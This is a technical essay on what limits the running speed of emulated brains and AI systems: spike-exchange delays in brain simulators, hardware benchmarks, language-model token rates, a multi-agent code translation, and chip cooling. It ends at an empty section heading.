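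Assume the same units as before and as many computers as k requires. Each cube has 1/k of the brain's volume and 1/k^(2/3) of the surface of a single cube holding the whole brain. It also exchanges data k times as often, so the load on each link grows only as the cube root of k. A link with a capacity of 10 units would be full at k = 1,000 instead of k = 10. With a thousand cubes, each would be about 1.1 centimetres wide, which fits the assumption about signal speed except for the fastest nerve fibres, whose signals can travel 12 centimetres in a millisecond.

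Simulators already make use of slow nerve signals. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe *CerebroSim*, a program that simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. On average, a message in this network was due 76 steps after the spike that caused it. The program sends urgent messages first and sends the rest while the processors are calculating. It also bundles messages, because they averaged only 357 bytes and the supercomputer's links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. These methods made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than standard communication routines did.

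The shortest delay was still only one step, so some messages always had to arrive by the next step. Doubling the number of computers from 9,216 to 18,432 made a simulation of half a brain only about 1.5 times faster, because the computers no longer had enough calculation to do while messages were in transit.

The program in *OACM* reduces the waiting differently, by letting processors run ahead for several steps without checking that every spike has arrived. If a spike arrives late, the neuron it affects returns to a saved earlier state and recalculates from there. If that neuron has already sent a spike in error, it sends an "anti-spike" to cancel it. On a model of a marmoset's brain, the program ran up to 1.4 times as fast as its predecessor. This modest gain depends on the processors rarely having to redo work. At a high k, messages would arrive later relative to the calculation, so the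 processors would have to redo more.

### More copies or a faster mind

In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at k = 1, but could not run one copy 1,000 times faster, because adding processors only increases the number of copies.

A graphics processor keeps the strengths of the network's connections in separate memory chips and has to fetch them for every update, which limits how fast a single copy of the network can run. Many copies can share each fetch with little extra work. Fetching also takes energy. According to *Brain Efficiency*, moving 10¹⁵ bits over 3 centimetres takes about 3 kilojoules, so 100 updates per second would take 300 kilowatts. In a brain, the connection strengths stay in the synapses and only the neurons' outputs travel, which is about 10,000 times less data.

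This argument is strongest when every processor's memory is full. Current graphics processors need roughly 30 milliseconds to read their whole memory. If an operator spread the network over 30 times as many processors, each would hold a thirtieth as much and could read it in 1 millisecond. More processors can make a single copy faster, although most of their memory would be empty. With three million processors instead of 1,000, reading would take about 10 microseconds and starting the routines another 10. If a brain step is 1 millisecond and each step takes about 20 microseconds to compute, k could reach about 50. Cannell is right that this would be an extremely wasteful way to gain speed, but cost and waiting times set the limit rather than the number of copies.

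The reference emulation would also need to read only the synapses that receive a spike, about one in a thousand at each step. But these synapses are scattered through memory, and graphics processors read scattered data much more slowly than data stored in order. The best result Senk and colleagues list for a single graphics processor is k = 3.7, on a network that would fill only about 2 gigabytes of memory.

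The copies can share one set of connection strengths only while those strengths are identical. Emulated people who form new memories would soon have different synapses, and each would then need separate computer memory. A thousand processors that could hold a thousand identical minds without lasting learning could hold only one mind that forms lasting memories.

Keeping the memory next to the processor avoids much of the fetching. Schöfmann and colleagues used chips that Graphcore designed for machine learning, in which each core has its own 624 kilobytes of fast memory. But each chip holds only about 0.9 gigabytes. Each synapse in the simulation takes up 7 bytes, so the 10¹⁵ synapses of the reference emulation would need almost eight million chips.

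CerebroSim saves memory by not storing its synapses. It creates them with a random number generator, so it can generate the same ones again whenever a spike arrives. In one test, this reduced memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation of a particular person could not do this, because that person's synapses are not random and would change with experience.

The most radical solution is a circuit in which every synapse both stores its strength and does its own calculation, as in a brain. Cannell expects such hardware to win out over graphics processors. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that an artificial brain of this kind could run at a thousand times the speed of a living one on about 10 kilowatts, if its designers could remove the heat. A full-size version would be harder to build, but small circuits of this type already exist and are the fastest brain models so far.

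### Speeds measured on one patch of cortex

The best evidence on speed comes from the model that Senk and colleagues review, which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with about 77,000 neurons, 300 million synapses and a realistic number of connections for every neuron. At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. The model then became a standard test for simulators and for neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the structure of the brain.

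| Year | Hardware | k | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 210 W |
| 2018 | 12 computers with ordinary processors | 0.4 | 3,900 W |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker with improved software | 1 | 580 W |
| 2022 | 2 computers with ordinary processors | 1.9 | 870 W |
| 2022 | 345 reconfigurable chips (IBM INC-3000) | 4 | 1,100 W |
| 2023 | 1 graphics processor | 3.7 | 260 W |
| 2023 | 35 reconfigurable chips (neuroAIx) | 20 | 920 W |
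| 2026 | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 | 290 W |

The power figures follow from the energy per synaptic event that each team reported. They are not fully comparable, because the last covers only the chips, while most of the others include the rest of the machine. All are very high for so little tissue. The model has about 960 million synaptic events per second, and at the reference emulation's 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per event, a brain would spend only about 20 microwatts on them. The Graphcore system runs faster, but it also uses over 600,000 times that much energy per event.

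Much of the improvement came from smaller transistors. Senk and colleagues find that k grew roughly with the square of the reduction in transistor size among ordinary and graphics processors. Specialised designs beat this trend. SpiNNaker's chips use a manufacturing process from the early 2000s, yet they matched the speed of far more modern processors. NeuroAIx uses chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, and it has extra links between distant chips so that spikes pass through fewer chips on the way.

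Researchers now aim for k = 100, which would let them study learning processes that take days. At that speed, each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time has to finish within one microsecond. Senk and colleagues think ordinary and graphics processors will have difficulty reaching even k = 10 without better algorithms, but they consider k = 100 plausible for specialised hardware with smaller transistors.

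### Analog chips

The neuromorphic system BrainScaleS-1 has reached k = 10,000. Each of its model neurons is an electronic circuit whose voltage follows nearly the same equations as the voltage of a real neuron, but changes 10,000 times faster. The formula for sequential depth does not apply to these circuits, because their voltages change continuously instead of being calculated step by step. All the circuits are on a single silicon wafer, so spikes do not have to travel through a computer network.

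The hardware that reaches this speed is less flexible and limits the size of the model. The wafer holds 43 million synapses, too few for the 300 million of the cortex model, so the team ran a reduced version with altered neurons and synapses. A newer system, BrainScaleS-2, is designed for a k of about 1,000. It has 131,072 synapses per chip, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full cortex model would need more than 2,000 chips.

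Signal delay would again limit speed if the faster system were scaled up. The 10¹⁵ synapses of the reference emulation would need about 23 million wafers, each 20 centimetres across, which would cover about 0.7 square kilometres if laid side by side. Light takes 2.8 microseconds to cross a square of that area, which would limit k to about 3,500 instead of 10,000. Stacking the wafers or fitting more synapses onto each would raise the limit.

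Digital circuits can also run without a clock. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) describes a network in which spikes travel through chains of simple logic gates, and the length of each chain sets the delay between two neurons. The shortest connections take about 11 nanoseconds on average, and the designers could make them shorter. If that delay represented 1 millisecond in a brain, the network would run at a k of about 90,000. However, the network does not model any particular brain tissue, so this figure shows only how fast such circuits can exchange spikes.

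### Larger networks

Simulations of larger parts of the brain have been much slower.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex (2026) | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 |
| Macaque visual areas (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics processors | 1/15 |
| Whole mouse cortex (2025) | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | 1/32 |
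| Large test network | 1.86 billion | 11 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 1/2,500 |

The macaque simulation comes from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). It joins 32 patches of cortex, each similar to the standard model and each on its own graphics processor. It has 80 times as many synapses as the record simulation of a single patch and runs 340 times slower. Part of the difference in speed is due to its older processors, which date from 2017. Golosio and colleagues say the main bottleneck in simulations of this type is the exchange of spikes between computers.

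The mouse simulation has about as many synapses as the macaque one but needed a vastly larger machine, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which has more than 158,000 nodes and draws about 30 megawatts at full load. The model covers 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, which led the project with the Allen Institute (UEC, 2025). It needs so much computing power mainly because it is so detailed. The technology news site GeekWire reports that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and calculates how they affect one another. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told the site that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The model still lacks learning and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions, and Arkhipov cautioned that being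 able to run a model does not make it accurate.

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists the K computer result among several older ones. An earlier simulation on the same machine, with 64 million neurons, took just under 600 seconds to simulate each second of activity. The network in the table had 29 times as many neurons and took about four times as long.

A larger network does not have to run slower if the machine grows with it. In tests of CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues increased both the network and the number of computers 128-fold, and the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency. Making a network of a given size run faster is harder, because each processor must handle fewer neurons and has less time to exchange spikes. In the full human-scale simulation, each core handled about 7,700 neurons. Reducing this to the 13 per core of the Graphcore record would take about 6.6 billion cores, and spikes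 would have to reach all of them within a few microseconds to match the record's speed.

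## How fast language models run

Language models already write many times faster than people, although simulations of large parts of the brain still run far slower than the brain. Whether or not the models are minds, they do work that people have to think to do, and engineers have analysed their delays in detail.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. To produce each token, the model calculates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one and adds it to the text. The next calculation uses that token as an input, so it can't start until the token has been picked.

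Each calculation also has a fixed internal order, because the model consists of layers and each layer works on the output of the one before it. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights), has 80 layers. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) counts four matrix multiplications per layer that must happen one after another. Every token, whether easy or hard to predict, therefore takes 320 of these steps in a row, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 320,000.

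A language model reads a prompt much faster than it writes a response, because it has all the prompt's tokens in advance and can process them in parallel. The vLLM project, which makes software for running language models, reports that a model with 397 billion parameters began to answer 10,000-token prompts in less than a second.

Speculative decoding helps a large model write faster. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. If it keeps three guesses on average and adds one token of its own, each pass produces four tokens on average. The gain depends on how predictable the text is.

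### The least time per token

A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to produce each token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates how long this takes for a model with 7 billion parameters on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor from 2020. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 14 gigabytes. The chip reads 2,039 gigabytes per second, so each token takes about 7 milliseconds and the model can write at most 145 tokens per second. The arithmetic, about two operations per weight, would take only 0.045 milliseconds.

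Many users can share each reading of the weights, as identical copies of a brain model can. On this chip, about 150 people with short texts could each receive 145 tokens per second before the arithmetic took longer than reading the weights. According to *SiFAR* (2026), most systems group users like this, accepting longer waits for each user in return for higher throughput.

A larger model needs several chips, each of which holds a part of every layer. They read their parts simultaneously, but after each matrix multiplication they must combine their partial results before they can continue. The least time per token is then

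layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + the longer of reading time and arithmetic time

Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, applies this formula to Llama 3 70B on Nvidia H100 chips. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes and one chip reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so N chips take 41.8/N milliseconds to read them all. The 320 exchanges take longer as N grows, because in each one the partial results travel around rings of about √N chips, making 2(√N − 1) hops of about one microsecond each.

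| Number of chips | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | about 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips. Beyond that, extra chips add more waiting time than they save, as in the record brain simulation. The arithmetic takes about 5 microseconds and happens during the reading, so it adds no time.

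Better connections would raise this limit. *Efficient LLM Inference*, an Nvidia study by Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), assumes that 128 chips can complete an exchange in 1.5 microseconds and that each weight takes up one byte instead of two. Llama 3 70B could then write about 2,100 tokens per second, nine times Erdil's figure, and the 405-billion-parameter version could write 776. The larger model has 126 layers, and Davies and colleagues count three exchanges in each, so communication would take 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds per token. Even with infinitely fast memory, it could not exceed about 1,760 tokens per second unless the exchanges also became faster.

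An exchange time of 1.5 microseconds is optimistic for today's software. Erdil finds a fixed delay in Nvidia's code of 6.8 microseconds per exchange, plus another 10 microseconds each time the number of servers involved doubles. Davies and colleagues conclude that new hardware could easily give one user more than 2,000 tokens per second, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or ways to produce several tokens at once.

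The speed limit set by signal delay is far higher. Light crosses a one-metre cabinet in 3.3 nanoseconds, so the 378 exchanges for one token of the 405-billion-parameter model would take at least 1.3 microseconds. That would allow almost 800,000 tokens per second, a thousand times the figure Davies and colleagues calculate for current memory.

Larger models are slower because they have more layers and more weights. Erdil estimates that the minimum time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's PaLM models fit this rule closely, with best times of 4 milliseconds at 8 billion parameters, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion.

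### Speeds in late 2026

The first seven speeds in the table come from Artificial Analysis's *LLM Leaderboard*, an independent comparison, in early November 2026. The other four are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model that makers of fast chips often use for demonstrations. Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026) lists all four. Taalas, the start-up that makes the fastest of these chips, says that it measured its own chip and Nvidia's, and that Artificial Analysis measured the Groq and Cerebras speeds.

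| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | undisclosed | ordinary servers | 94 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | undisclosed | ordinary servers | 89 |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | undisclosed | ordinary servers | 67 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion, 95 billion active | ordinary servers | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (maximum effort) | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | ordinary servers | 81 |
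| Hermes 4 405B | 405 billion | ordinary servers | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | ordinary servers | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Nvidia B200 | 594 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Groq | 600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Cerebras | about 2,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | 17,000 |

Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro use only some of their weights, called active weights, for each token. The sizes for DeepSeek come from *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, which reports a similar speed of 78 tokens per second. Llama 3.3 70B generates tokens 2.2 times as fast as Hermes 4 405B, close to the 2.4 times that the square-root rule predicts.

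Most of these services run well below what their hardware allows, because speed costs money. vLLM describes an installation that ran DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, at 230 tokens per second, more than four times what most providers report. Davies and colleagues put the limit for a DeepSeek model of that size at 661 tokens per second on 128 chips. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode for that model that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Anthropic does not disclose the model's size.

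The chips at the bottom of the table spend less time reading weights. Cerebras makes a chip 57 times larger than an H100, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, enough for all the weights of a small model. In a live demonstration, Willison (2024) saw it run Llama 3.1 8B at 1,833 tokens per second. The company reported 450 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Taalas builds the weights into the transistors, so the chip does not have to fetch them. Each chip can therefore run only one model, although The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* notes that users can adjust the model with small add-on sets of weights.

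It is uncertain whether this approach works for large models. The Kaitchup reports a simulation in which many Taalas chips run DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at about 12,000 tokens per second. That leaves 83 microseconds per token, or 1.4 microseconds for each of the model's 61 layers. Davies and colleagues allow more time than that for a single exchange between many chips. The design would need much faster connections, or a way to keep most of the communication inside individual chips.

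### Compared with people

English speakers talk at roughly 150 words a minute, read silently at about 240 and type at perhaps 50, though people vary a good deal.

| Human activity | Tokens per second | A model at 90 tokens per second is faster by | A model at 17,000 is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1.1 | 80 times | 15,000 times |
| Speaking | 3.3 | 27 times | 5,100 times |
| Silent reading | 5.3 | 17 times | 3,200 times |

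So a leading model on an ordinary server writes faster than anyone can read, and Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip could write 100,000 words, enough for a book, in about eight seconds. Models have a larger advantage in reading. vLLM's model took in 10,000 tokens within a second, and a person would need about half an hour to read them, so the model was at least 1,900 times faster.

None of these ratios is a speed factor, because a language model has no natural pace to set as k = 1. The human figures are also a poor baseline for the speed of thought, because the mouth and fingers limit speaking and typing, and a writer may think for ten minutes about one sentence.

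Counting sequential steps does not help much either, because the human count depends on what counts as a step. A speaker takes about 0.3 seconds per token. That is 300 steps of the reference emulation, close to the 320 sequential matrix multiplications that Llama 3 70B needs per token. But it is only 15 steps if each step is the 20 milliseconds that a neuron usually seems to need to react. There is also no reason to think that a matrix multiplication accomplishes as much as either kind of step.

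### Long reasoning uses up the gain

Even between two language models, tokens per second is a poor guide to how soon each will finish a task, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Most leading models now reason at length before they answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of programming tasks while using fewer tokens than any other system tested.

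The same model can also spend very different numbers of tokens on the same work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model's five effort settings, which control how long it reasons. From the lowest to the highest, its speed hardly changes, at 49 and 45 tokens per second, but the tokens it needs for the whole set of tests rise from 10.3 million to 54.3 million. The average time per task rises from 3.1 minutes to 19.2, and the score from 43 to 57. (The speed of 67 in the earlier table is not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, by late November the organisation was also counting the wait before the first token.)

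A model with a high output speed can therefore be slow to answer. In the early November list, Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort wrote 235 tokens per second but took 282 seconds to complete a reply. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort wrote only 94 tokens per second but took 7 seconds. Haiku scored somewhat higher, 36 against 31, so the extra reasoning brought some benefit. Anthropic does not disclose the size of either model.

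Models have become more capable partly by reasoning for longer. As of 23 November, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort topped Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, taking an average of 41.5 minutes per task. Faster hardware would shorten this, but developers may well use the time saved for more reasoning.

### Sixty-four agents and one program

The largest gains in working speed so far have come from running many copies of a model. For example, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, supervised about 64 copies of the model working at once. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

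The agents finished the project about 33 times sooner than Sumner estimated the engineers would have, but they also put in more hours of work. Sixty-four agents running day and night for 11 days worked about 17,000 hours, while three engineers work roughly 6,000 hours in a year. On these figures, each agent accomplished only about a third as much per hour as an engineer would have. The comparison is rough because it relies on one person's guess about the human effort and assumes that all the agents were running the whole time.

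The agents produced 690 million tokens, or about 730 per second in total but only 11 per agent. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives speeds of 55 to 69 tokens per second for a later model in the same series, of undisclosed size. These figures also suggest that the agents spent most of their time on things other than writing, such as reading code and waiting for tools. At one point, a single slow search command froze the disk for minutes.

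The job was unusually easy to divide. Bun's code was in 1,448 files, and agents could translate many of them at once. They could also divide up the roughly 16,000 errors produced by the first attempt to compile the result. But within two minutes of the start, some agents were running commands that disturbed the others' unfinished work, so Sumner had to forbid those commands and split the agents into four groups with separate copies of the code.

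The main stages still had to happen one after another. The agents could not test the program until it compiled, and then it crashed on startup. After the first full round of automatic tests, it took two days to reduce the number of failing test files from 972 to 23, and another day and a half to get every test passing on Linux. More agents would have done little to shorten a stage in which each repair revealed the next fault.

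One agent writing nonstop at 62 tokens per second would have needed 129 days to produce the same 690 million tokens. At 17,000 tokens per second, it would have needed 11 hours, without having to coordinate with other agents. No model capable of this work runs at that speed yet. If one did, it would spend most of its time waiting for the compiler and Bun's tests, some of which take more than a minute.

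## Heat from switching and how it is carried away

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and the faster it runs, the more heat it produces. If the heat cannot escape as fast as the chips produce it, they get hotter until they fail. Heat would limit a brain-sized machine to a far lower speed than signal delay would. A larger machine is easier to cool, but its signals have farther to travel, so a designer has to consider both limits.

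### Where the heat comes from

A digital circuit represents a 1 by holding a wire at the supply voltage V and a 0 by holding it at zero. The wire and the transistors attached to it store electric charge, and the charge they store per volt is their capacitance, C. To change a 0 into a 1, the circuit draws a charge of C × V from the supply, which takes an energy of C × V². Half of this energy ends up stored on the wire, and the other half becomes heat in the transistor that lets the current through. When the wire returns to 0, the stored half becomes heat as well. A full cycle therefore costs C × V², whether it takes a nanosecond or a second. (Adiabatic circuits, which change the voltage gradually, are an exception.)

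For a whole chip, the switching power is

power = a × C × V² × f

where C is now the chip's total capacitance, f the clock frequency and a the fraction of the capacitance that goes through a cycle in each tick. Consider a billion wires of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) each, at 0.82 volts, the supply voltage that *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) gives for Nvidia's Rubin graphics processor. If a tenth of them switch in each tick of a two-gigahertz clock, they give off about 134 watts.

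Transistors also leak some current when they are off. In a well-optimised design, this leakage adds about 30% to the switching power, according to *CPU DB*, a history of microprocessors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues based on data from 790 models. Wires can account for more of the switching power than transistors do, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) attributes 30% to 60% of a chip's energy use to wires and the amplifiers along them.

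At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock frequency doubles the switching power. The chip also does twice as much work per second, so the energy per operation stays the same. But transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, because a higher voltage drives more current, which charges the wires sooner. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the frequency, power grows as the cube of the frequency. Doubling the speed then takes eight times the power and four times the energy per operation.

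Real chips usually fall somewhere between these two cases. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* describes an increase in Rubin's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, partly to allow higher clock speeds. Under the cube rule, this 28% increase would make the clock only about 9% faster, even if none of the extra power went to the memory.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

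Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz and used half a watt. Some thirty years later, processors ran several thousand times faster. Smaller transistors made much of this possible. In 1974 Robert Dennard showed how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. If engineers halve every dimension and the voltage, each transistor has half the capacitance and needs an eighth of the energy to switch. Four times as many fit into the same area, and each can switch twice as often, so the heat per unit of area is unchanged.

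In practice, the voltage fell too slowly. Danowitz and colleagues find that manufacturers kept it at 5 volts for years because other components used that voltage, then lowered it roughly in proportion to the square root of transistor size. Designers also raised clock frequencies faster than transistors improved, by splitting the processing of each instruction into many short stages. Intel's 80386 of 1985 had two stages, and a later version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30.

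Between these processors, transistors became 16 times smaller, voltage fell by a factor of four, and frequency rose by a factor of 200. Capacitance per unit of area grows as transistors shrink, so heat per unit of area should have risen by a factor of 16 × 200 / 4² = 200. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that it had risen by a factor of a little over 32 by 2005. Designers had avoided the rest of the increase by methods such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip, but the savings had levelled off.

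The voltage could not fall much further either. A transistor turns on only when its input exceeds a threshold voltage, and the supply has to stay well above that threshold for the transistor to switch quickly and reliably. Lowering the threshold makes the transistor leak more current when it is off. In 2014 Markov wrote that supply voltages had settled between 0.5 and 2 volts, and Rubin's 0.82 volts is still within that range.

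In 2004 Intel cancelled a four-gigahertz processor because its heat would have required awkward cooling. Other manufacturers also stopped pursuing higher frequencies. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives power as the main reason. Transistors kept getting faster, so their switching speed was not the obstacle.

Manufacturers began putting several processor cores on each chip instead. In the ideal case, two cores at half the frequency and half the voltage do as much work as one core at full speed, with a quarter of the power. Using more, slower cores improves throughput but slows any single chain of steps. Markov reports that circuits running slowly, near or below the threshold voltage, may use 100 times less energy. The same trade-off applies to an emulated mind, which would use the least energy per step if run slowly.

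### Twenty megawatts in the space of a brain

If a machine used the same energy per synaptic event as a brain, the reference emulation would need 20 × k watts. At k = 10⁶ that is 20 megawatts, two thirds of what the Fugaku supercomputer draws at full load. *Brain Efficiency* gives 10 megawatts for the same speed because it assumes the brain uses 10 watts.

Each year of mental activity would take about 175 kilowatt-hours whatever the value of k, whether the year took a year by the clock or 32 seconds. Once the voltage has to rise as well, each year of thought takes more energy. Hanson, in *Scales*, thinks speeds of at least a million times a brain's are feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough to use the fastest circuits.

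Cooling is harder than supplying the power. A brain-sized machine has an outer surface of about 600 square centimetres, so at 20 megawatts it would have to shed 33,000 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 0.03 for the living brain. If the machine could lose heat only by radiating it, its surface would have to reach about 8,800 kelvin, compared with 5,800 for the surface of the Sun. *Brain Efficiency* also concludes that such a machine would be hotter than the Sun, although it uses a surface of 100 square centimetres, a sixth of the correct area.

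### What liquid cooling can do

Heat passes from a chip into a coolant only if the chip is hotter than the coolant, and the temperature difference grows with the heat flux. Electronics Cooling's *In-Package Direct-on-Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid-Compatible Manifold* (2025) describes a device that sprays water directly onto a chip through 25 small openings. At 300 watts per square centimetre, the measured heat transfer implies that the chip was about 38 degrees warmer than the incoming water. At 1,000 watts per square centimetre, it would be about 125 degrees warmer than the water, which would put it well above the article's 80 °C limit for reliable operation. According to the article, AI chips at full power produce up to about 200 watts per square centimetre, with local peaks near 1,000. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (Zhou, Zhou and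 Yue, 2026) reports that some local hot spots now exceed 1,000.

Laboratory systems remove considerably more heat by bringing the coolant closer to the source. In the early 1980s researchers cut narrow channels into the silicon and removed 790 watts per square centimetre. Huo and Sun (2025), in *Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink*, let the water boil, which absorbs much more heat per litre than warming it does. They removed 1,682 watts per square centimetre, and 2,500 at a higher flow rate. However, their device is meant for silicon carbide, which can operate at up to 200 °C. Silicon chips typically have to stay below 85 °C, which is too cool for water to boil at normal pressure.

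Cooling without boiling has since reached similar levels. Babar (2025), in *Next-Gen Cooling*, reports that a team at Peking University removed 3,000 watts per square centimetre with channels and jets of liquid inside the device, using 0.9 watts per square centimetre to pump the coolant. *Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics* (2026) describes a silicon test chip that stayed below 100 °C at more than 2,000 watts per square centimetre when cooled with room-temperature water.

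The table shows what each heat flux would allow for a brain-sized machine that uses 20 watts at k = 1.

| Case | Heat flux (W/cm²) | Highest k at the size of a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Living brain | 0.03 | 1 |
| AI chip at full power | 200 | 6,000 |
| Local hot spot on a chip | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Silicon test chip cooled with water (2026) | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Peking University's cooler (2025) | 3,000 | 90,000 |
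| Needed for k = 10⁶ | 33,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even the best of these systems falls short of a millionfold speed-up by a factor of 11. They have also cooled only small areas, and Huo and Sun heated just one square centimetre. In work on cooling large chips, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2026, *Flow boiling heat transfer in a lotus leaf-inspired microchannel heat sink*) reached 267 watts per square centimetre over about three square centimetres. They used a liquid other than water, so area may not be the only reason for the lower figure.

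The figures in the table also hold only if heat can easily reach the surface from inside the machine. In a solid ball of silicon the size of a brain, running at k = 30,000, the centre would have to be about 3,000 degrees hotter than the surface for the heat to flow out. Coolant would therefore have to run through the interior. At k = 10⁶, the machine would need 95 litres of water every second, 73 times its own volume, if the water warmed by 50 degrees on its way through.

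### Space for hardware and space for cooling

A machine could spread the same heat over more surface by being larger. But if a designer enlarges it by adding hardware at the same density, the volume that produces heat grows faster than the surface that sheds it. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg works out the largest possible sphere in empty space, where heat can leave only as radiation. If each cubic metre gives off P watts, a sphere of radius R produces (4/3)πR³P watts. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so the sphere can shed 4πR²σT⁴ watts. Setting the two equal gives

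R = 3σT⁴/P

Sandberg takes 3,600 kelvin as the highest temperature at which molecular matter stays solid. At the power density of a human brain, about 14,300 watts per cubic metre, a sphere that radiates its heat from its surface can have a radius of up to 2 kilometres. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, which Sandberg uses as a rough figure for processors, the limit is 29 centimetres.

The formula depends heavily on temperature. At 3,600 kelvin, a surface radiates about 950 watts per square centimetre, almost as much heat as liquid cooling removes at 1 kilowatt per square centimetre, and a brain-sized machine could run at k = 29,000. At 85 °C, the limit for silicon, it could reach only about k = 3.

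Sandberg then considers a sphere with coolant pipes running from the inside to the surface. The pipes take up space, and the outer layers have to leave room for the pipes that carry heat from everything deeper inside. Let V(R) be the volume of computing hardware within radius R, and X the heat that one square metre of pipe cross-section can carry. The hardware within R produces P × V watts, so the pipes crossing the sphere at that radius need an area of PV/X. The rest of the area is available for hardware:

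V′(R) = 4πR² − PV/X

The pipes take up little room in a small sphere but occupy nearly the whole surface of a large one. The volume of hardware, V, then approaches 4πR²X/P. This grows only as R², so the hardware's share of the sphere falls as 1/R.

In Sandberg's example, the hardware gives off about 62 kilowatts per cubic metre and the pipes carry 100 kilowatts per square metre. For a sphere with a radius of one kilometre, the formula allows about 20 million cubic metres of hardware, or 0.5% of the sphere's volume. (Sandberg gives 7.7 million, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If the hardware gave off a thousandth as much heat, it could fill 86% of the sphere.

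Chip designers face the same conflict on a scale of millimetres. Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, simulated memory chips standing upright on a graphics processor, with strips of silicon, copper or diamond between them to conduct heat away. In a 3-millimetre stack with silicon strips, the hottest point reached 103 °C, compared with 122 °C for the same amount of memory stacked flat. Taller stacks were hotter with every material, and height was the most important limit. In a 5-millimetre stack with copper strips, doubling the memory raised the peak from 100 °C to 119 °C because the added memory took space from the copper.

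Folding the surface does not avoid the problem, because heat from the inner folds still has to pass through the smallest convex surface that encloses the machine (Earley 2020, *Engines of Parsimony*). If no technology can carry more than q watts through each square metre, the total power can be at most q times the area of that surface. Sandberg's formula gives the same result, since P × V approaches 4πR² × X in a large sphere. In ordinary computing, every operation gives off a fixed amount of heat, so the maximum number of operations per second grows only with the surface area.

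### The joint limit

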